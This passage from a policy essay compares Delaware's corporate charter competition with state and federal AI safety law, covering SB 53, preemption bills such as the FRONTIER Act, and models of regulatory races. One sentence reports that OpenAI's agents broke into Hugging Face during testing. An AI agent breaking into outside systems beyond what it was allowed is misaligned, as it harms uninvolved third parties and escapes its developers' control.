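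| People in many places, on a catastrophic scale | A model helps someone start a pandemic | Mainly rules that apply before the model does harm | No state bears most of the harm, and the developer can't pay for it |

Competition is most defensible for harms to users. A user who dislikes one product's safeguards can buy another, and residents can vote out a state government that lets developers endanger them. Oates and Schwab's result is a reasonable guide to the second row too, because the costs and benefits still fall within one state, but only if the state's government can measure them and listens to the people affected.

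When harm crosses borders, a state's rule may not protect the people it was meant to protect. Suppose California requires a safeguard against cyberattacks, and a developer adds it only for users in California. Someone in another state can still use the ordinary version to attack a Californian hospital. A separate version for California can protect Californians from bad advice the model gives them, but not from what people elsewhere do with the model.

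Some harm doesn't involve a customer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company with no say in how OpenAI tested them. In his criticism of Vogel's California effect, Swire argues that a large market can set standards for the cars people drive there, but has much less power over pollution from the factory that makes them in another state. Testing a model inside a laboratory is more like running the factory than selling the car. A government can refuse to let in an unsafe product, but it has less control over an experiment in another country, even if an accident there would harm its own residents.

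California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk regardless of where the victims live, so its definition covers people whom a narrowly self-interested state would ignore. It also requires reports about models that a developer uses internally. California's willingness to pass the law is some evidence that states don't care only about their own voters, though the law's modest cost weakens that evidence.

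### Racing another country

Countries have a further reason to weaken their rules if they think a rival might use AI against them. American politicians and companies often make this argument about China. Senator Ted Cruz has argued that the United States should win by out-innovating China, without European-style regulation. In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Developers that stress AI's dangers make related arguments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security, but that pausing its development would hand power to adversaries.

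Countries may have a reason besides saving money to weaken their AI safety rules. If a hostile government gained a large military lead through AI, people in other countries would suffer, and their own strict safety rules wouldn't protect them. A country might reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of accidents to prevent that.

Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes these and similar statements and argues that weakening safety rules to win the race defeats its own purpose. He disputes three assumptions behind this strategy. The first is that a country can keep its lead, and he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that rules greatly slow companies down, and he argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that moving faster makes a country safer.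 Abiri expects weaker oversight to help hostile states spread disinformation, then to make biological weapons easier to build, and eventually to lead companies to release systems they can't control.

A simple game shows what divides the two sides. Suppose two countries each decide whether to drop their safety rules. A country that drops them gains 3 points of strategic advantage and its rival loses 3, but the added accident risk lowers both countries' scores by 2. The table shows one country's scores.

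| The country's choice | Rival keeps its rules | Rival drops its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its rules | 0 | −5 |
| Drop its rules | +1 | −4 |

The country does better by dropping its rules, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both drop their rules and end up at −4, when they could have had 0 by keeping them. Each would gain from an agreement to keep the rules, but neither should keep them if the other does not.

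Now suppose the strategic advantage is worth only 1 point, because the rival soon catches up. A country that drops its rules then gains 1 point and loses 2 to accidents, so it should keep them even if its rival doesn't. This is closer to Abiri's view that a country harms its own security by dropping its rules, apart from the effect on everyone else.

His evidence on the first assumption doesn't fully support that conclusion. A lead is worth less if a rival can catch up quickly, but a narrow gap also means that a short delay could lose the lead. Even a brief lead might matter a lot if the country could use it to develop better AI faster or gain a lasting military advantage. We can't tell from benchmark scores how likely that is.

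The strength of the security argument also depends on how burdensome the rules are. SB 53's reporting duties are unlikely to decide a contest between great powers. The argument has much more force against a rule that delays every release by six months. Governments may also respond to the argument by relaxing some rules and keeping others. Abiri notes that China dropped a plan for blanket advance licensing of generative AI in 2023 but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

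### A weak rule on the wrong company

A weak safety rule can leave a product less safe than no rule would. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that share the work of making an AI product. One develops a general-purpose model to a certain level of safety. The other adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

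In the simplest version, the product's revenue equals its final level of safety, and each company's cost equals the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally and face no rules, each adds 0.25, and the product's safety reaches 0.50. If the government then requires the adapter to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49, the original developer can add nothing, knowing that the adapter must do all the work or give up the business.

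| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and adapter 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The rule lowers safety only slightly in this case, but it eliminates almost all the adapter's profit, mostly through higher safety costs, and raises the developer's profit by about 30%. A weaker rule would lower safety more. With the same equal split, a minimum of 0.38 would still lead the developer to add nothing, and the adapter would stop at 0.38, about a quarter below the safety level without any rule.

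The last row shows why companies might welcome regulation. Both would earn more if each did more safety work, but without a rule the adapter would gain by doing less than it had promised. Rules on both companies let each rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues also simulated three adapters, with companies investing in performance as well as safety, and found that a rule on the adapters alone lowered safety for two of the three.

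In the simple model, a rule can backfire only if it requires less safety than the companies would have provided without it. The model also assumes that customers notice safety and pay for it. That assumption fits a hospital buying a screening tool better than it fits the risk of a catastrophe that would mostly harm people other than the customers. Companies might provide little protection against such a risk even without a rule, so a weak rule could reduce it only slightly.

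The result is still a warning for a state that regulates only the local businesses that adapt AI models, perhaps because it hopes to attract developers. If its rule is lenient, a distant developer could do less safety work and leave a local hospital or bank to make up for it. The state could reduce this risk by also regulating developers that sell there, as the EU does.

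## What a national rule does to competition between states

When states ignore harm outside their borders, a national rule is the usual remedy. Cary proposed one for corporate law in 1974. He thought it unrealistic to expect Congress to make large companies take federal charters, so his plan would let them keep choosing a state but hold them to federal minimum standards in all of them. Directors, officers and controlling shareholders would owe duties under federal law. Deals between a company and its directors would have to be fair, shareholders would vote on more transactions, and companies could no longer issue nonvoting shares.

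States could still have competed for charters by offering better judges or clearer statutes, but not by offering managers less liability than the federal minimum. Congress never passed a general law setting such a minimum, but it has taken over particular subjects, such as insider trading. Some scholars think the possibility that it will take over more has influenced Delaware all along.

### Washington as Delaware's rival

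Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that the state's main rival is the federal government. When a corporate issue becomes important, the federal government takes it over or threatens to, and Delaware's judges and legislators know this even without an explicit threat. State laws survive only if federal officials can tolerate them.

One of Roe's examples is going-private deals, in which a controlling shareholder buys out everyone else. In the 1970s the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering strict rules for these deals. In 1977 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a majority shareholder needed a genuine business purpose for forcing out the minority. The court dropped that test in 1983, when a new administration had little interest in regulating corporations. Roe also applies the theory to takeovers, where fear of Congress could explain why Delaware's antitakeover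 statute was milder than other states'. In 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress went beyond threats and passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The timing doesn't prove that Delaware was responding to Washington. Delaware's court gave minority shareholders other protection when it dropped the business-purpose test, and Romano's explanation for the mild takeover statute is that Delaware charters bidders as well as targets. But if Roe is even partly right, Delaware's law is weaker evidence about charter competition than either side assumed, because the state might have adopted good or bad law under pressure to keep Congress from intervening.

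Romano replied that the core of corporate law stayed with the states. Federal law mostly governs disclosure and share trading, while states decide what directors owe the company and when shareholders can sue them. The US Supreme Court reinforced this division in 1977, when it refused to treat an unfair merger as securities fraud if the company had disclosed the facts. Roe can answer that Congress left these subjects to the states because it found Delaware's rules tolerable. That may be true, but Roe could give the same explanation for almost anything Delaware did.

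Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock took a middle view in a 2005 article, arguing that the federal government usually leaves corporate law alone and is a threat to Delaware mainly after scandals, when angry voters want Congress to act. SB 21 fits this view well. Delaware weakened minority shareholders' protection in 2025, when no scandal on the scale of Enron had put controlling shareholders on the national agenda, and the state was evidently more worried about losing companies than about any response from Congress.

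### When the federal rule is poor

A law that Congress passes after a scandal may not be a good one. Among other things, Sarbanes-Oxley required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, stopped auditors from selling many other services to their clients, banned most company loans to executives, and made chief executives certify the accounts. Romano reviewed the research on such mandates and concluded that it didn't show they made companies more valuable. Kahan points out that many of the studies don't show a loss of value either, and that a Congress that overreacts to scandals could still regulate reasonably well the rest of the time.

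The most expensive part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required managers to assess their company's financial controls and outside auditors to check the assessment. The SEC expected this to cost the average company about $91,000 a year, excluding auditors' fees. A 2005 survey of 217 mostly large companies found an average first-year cost of about $4.4 million, and auditors' fees made up less than a third of it. Regulators repeatedly postponed the auditor's check for small companies, but Congress didn't permanently exempt them until 2010. Because the rule was national, a company that thought it wasteful couldn't escape it by reincorporating in another state, such as by leaving Delaware for Nevada.

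Critics of charter competition accept that managers would lobby Congress too, but argue that this lobbying would start from neutral law, whereas state law already favours managers. Kahan answers that Delaware has a reason to resist lobbyists that Congress lacks, because it would lose charters if a new law made it less attractive. He also expects Congress to adopt useful innovations more slowly than Delaware, and to give more weight to workers and creditors. Two leading candidates for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination proposed federal corporate laws with strong protections for labour. Whether giving these groups more weight would be an improvement depends on how much one cares about people other than shareholders.

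### Floors, ceilings and bans

Cary proposed a federal floor, which leaves stricter state rules in force. Congress can also set a ceiling, which displaces those stricter rules, or ban state rules without replacing them. Suppose one state requires no outside audit of frontier developers, another requires one every year, and Congress is considering requiring one every two years.

| What Congress does | Audits under the lenient state's law and federal law | Audits under the strict state's law and federal law | What states can still compete on |
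|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Every year | How strict to be |
| Sets a floor | Every two years | Every year | Rules stricter than the federal one |
| Sets a ceiling | Every two years | Every two years | Enforcement, if Congress allows it, and other subjects |
| Bans state rules without a replacement | None | None | Other subjects only |

If audit rules depended on where a developer was chartered, the developer could choose the state that requires no audits, and a federal floor would then require one every two years. Cary wanted a floor for this reason. But state AI laws mostly apply based on where the customer is. A developer that sells in both states already needs an audit every year, so the floor would not affect it, while a ceiling at the same level would halve its audits.

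Competition for charters can lead every company to incorporate in the most lenient state, but when a state's rules cover any AI model sold there, developers can end up following the rules of the strictest large state everywhere. AI companies that dislike state rules therefore have much more to gain from a national ceiling than Delaware companies would. A national floor still protects people if a developer makes a weaker version for lenient states, or if the strict state later repeals its law.

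None of the three stops states from competing for developers' investment. Revesz warned, in writing about pollution, that a state that can't relax one rule may relax another. Under a ceiling on audits, states could still offer developers cheap electricity, low taxes or protection from lawsuits, unless Congress covered those subjects too.

Banning state rules without replacing them can be sensible when Congress knows what it wants to deregulate. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 in *AI Federalism* (2025). The act barred state rules on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut federal regulation of them, because Congress decided that competition would serve passengers better. States kept their laws on damaged luggage and airport zoning. By 1978, governments had decades of experience with air travel.

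### From the moratorium to the litigation task force

The first major federal proposal on state AI laws would have blocked them without putting federal rules in their place, and it was far broader than the airline law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law aimed specifically at AI. Its supporters in the Senate shortened it to five years, added exceptions and tied it to new federal money for broadband. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the budget bill. In November congressional Republicans tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

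President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

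An executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law already forbids the state law, and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on California's pork law makes one obvious constitutional argument harder. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission offered another argument by proposing a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to displace state law.

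Courts had not settled either argument by late November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the commission's theory would produce a ruling before Congress passed a statute. Colorado's act would have been the best test. xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court, but in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements.

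Colorado weakened its law while the federal government was threatening it, which seems to fit Roe's theory. But the state might have rewritten the law anyway, because the governor had asked for changes when he signed the original act in 2024 and the legislature had already delayed it. The federal government also wanted looser rules, whereas in the 1970s case Roe described, it wanted stricter rules than Delaware's.

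### Bills that would replace state law

After the moratorium failed, its supporters needed to offer something in exchange for displacing state law. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the federal bill with licensed verification organisations. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office described the Californian, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized", although the draft didn't distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general would have enforced the federal standards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

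It was unclear how many other laws it would have displaced. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thinks courts would have looked at what a state law does in practice, however it was worded. In 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk, because a federal law barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses. California had regulated the sale of the meat, but slaughterhouses could comply only by changing how they worked. No such federal clause applied to the pork law that the court upheld in 2023.

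Similarly, a state might require companies that run chatbots to protect children. If they could comply only by changing how they trained the model, a court might treat the rule as one about development. Bullock expected the draft to displace parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and he was more worried about laws that states hadn't yet written. He considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

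Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause bars new state obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for children, and control over what their own agencies buy. This is close to Bullock's earlier recommendation to displace state law only where Congress replaces it with a federal rule.

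In those three areas the bill sets a fairly high ceiling. A developer could owe up to $1 million per day for each violation, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously. The commerce secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three state laws gives an official. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer could challenge either in court.

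The House sent the *FRONTIER Act* to committee on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that in September senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft Senate bill. It would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes, let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell how many state laws the bill would displace.

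Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act with what she calls "floor preemption". The bill would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave stronger ones in place. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

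| Proposal | Federal safety rules | Effect on stricter state rules |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Displaces almost all laws aimed at AI |
| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Transparency, audits, incident reports | Displaces laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar, plus emergency orders | Displaces new obligations in three areas |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty to prevent catastrophes, power to block models | Displaces state AI laws, to an unknown extent |
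| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Leaves them standing |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, emergency powers | Leaves them standing |

A floor may still lead to lawsuits, because it isn't always clear which law is stricter. Suppose federal law gives developers five days to report any serious incident, while a state gives them two days but counts only incidents that injure someone. The state's deadline is stricter, but its law covers fewer incidents. If a court treated the state law as weaker, developers would have five days to report an injury instead of two. Otherwise, they would have to follow both laws.

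Any bill that hasn't passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. A Democratic majority makes a ceiling less likely, but a floor would still need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. President Trump, who ordered the challenges to state laws, could also veto it.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a single national rule often argue that differing state laws are hardest on small companies. If five states passed different AI laws and each cost $400,000 a year to follow, the total would be $2 million. That is 10% of revenue for a start-up that earns $20 million a year, but 0.01% for a developer that earns $20 billion.

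This is a good argument about laws that cover many businesses, such as Colorado's original act. It is much weaker for the frontier laws, whose heaviest duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act mainly displaces rules that don't apply to small companies, so it would do little for them.

A stronger argument is that one state can end up setting the rules for every state. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, cites Dean Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who worry that a single state's view of the right trade-off between risk and innovation may not represent the country's. If California delayed every release by six months and developers didn't make a separate version for the state, people in Ohio would wait too, even though they can't vote in California. Congress can weigh the benefits and drawbacks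 for the whole country.

Delaware's law also governs most of the largest American companies, but they chose it and can leave. Under the internal affairs doctrine, they also have to follow only one state's law on their internal affairs. AI developers have neither advantage, so their complaint about conflicting rules deserves more weight than the same complaint from a Delaware company.

The federal government can also do some things better than states can. Bullock notes that Illinois's audit law doesn't explicitly authorize the state to write detailed rules, and that developers choose and pay their auditors. He expects auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible, much as auditors in Gujarat did. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards for their work. It could also demand more of companies such as xAI, which he says complies with California's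 law by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only in general terms.

The best argument for federal law is that it would build expertise in Washington and give an agency power over auditors. A federal floor, which would let states adopt stricter rules, would do both as well as a ceiling would. Supporters of a ceiling therefore have to show that stricter state rules would do enough harm to justify giving them up.

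### The case for keeping state rules

California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier AI laws between September 2025 and mid-2026, while Congress was still considering drafts. In June 2025 Salib, a law professor, argued that people who worry about AI catastrophes should support New York's bill instead of waiting for a better federal one that might never come. He reasoned that a first state law couldn't create a patchwork, and that later states would find it easier to copy a good law than to write an incompatible one. If bad state laws did spread, Congress could still displace them.

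Salib's prediction about copying has held up well in New York and Illinois. He also expected no federal action on AI safety for years. Congress still hasn't passed a law, but the Trump administration has changed its position more than he expected. It set up voluntary federal reviews of new models in June 2026 and used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models later that month.

State laws also protect against harm if Congress fails to act. Suppose they now prevent $200 million of harm a year and a new federal law would prevent $300 million. If risks stay the same, a federal ceiling, which bars stricter state laws, would prevent an extra $100 million of harm a year. But suppose AI becomes more dangerous, and stricter state laws would have prevented $700 million of harm while Congress left its own law unchanged. The ceiling would then allow an extra $400 million of harm a year. With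 these figures, the ceiling reduces harm on average only if the chance of the second outcome is below 20%. A federal floor, which allows stricter state laws, would prevent the extra $100 million of harm in the first case and lose nothing in the second, though companies would have to pay to comply with any stricter state rules.

Experience with Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that Congress might well leave a poor law unchanged for years. Bullock has a similar fear about AI, because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A ceiling set in 2026 could outlast the conditions it was written for. A poor federal corporate law would leave companies with no alternative, whereas a poor AI ceiling would leave none for the people whom stricter state laws could have protected.

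SB 21, however, is a reason not to trust states too much. Delaware passed it quickly when controlling shareholders threatened to leave, and a state that wants a developer's data centres could weaken its AI law just as quickly. A federal floor would limit how far the state could weaken its law, and so would a federal ceiling with strong rules.

Roe's theory offers some support for keeping both levels of government involved. If Delaware behaved better when it feared Congress, a federal government that can step in may improve state law without displacing it. States can put similar pressure on Congress, since some of the transparency rules in the June draft come almost word for word from California's law. A broad federal ceiling would weaken that pressure, because states could no longer try out stricter rules for Congress to copy.
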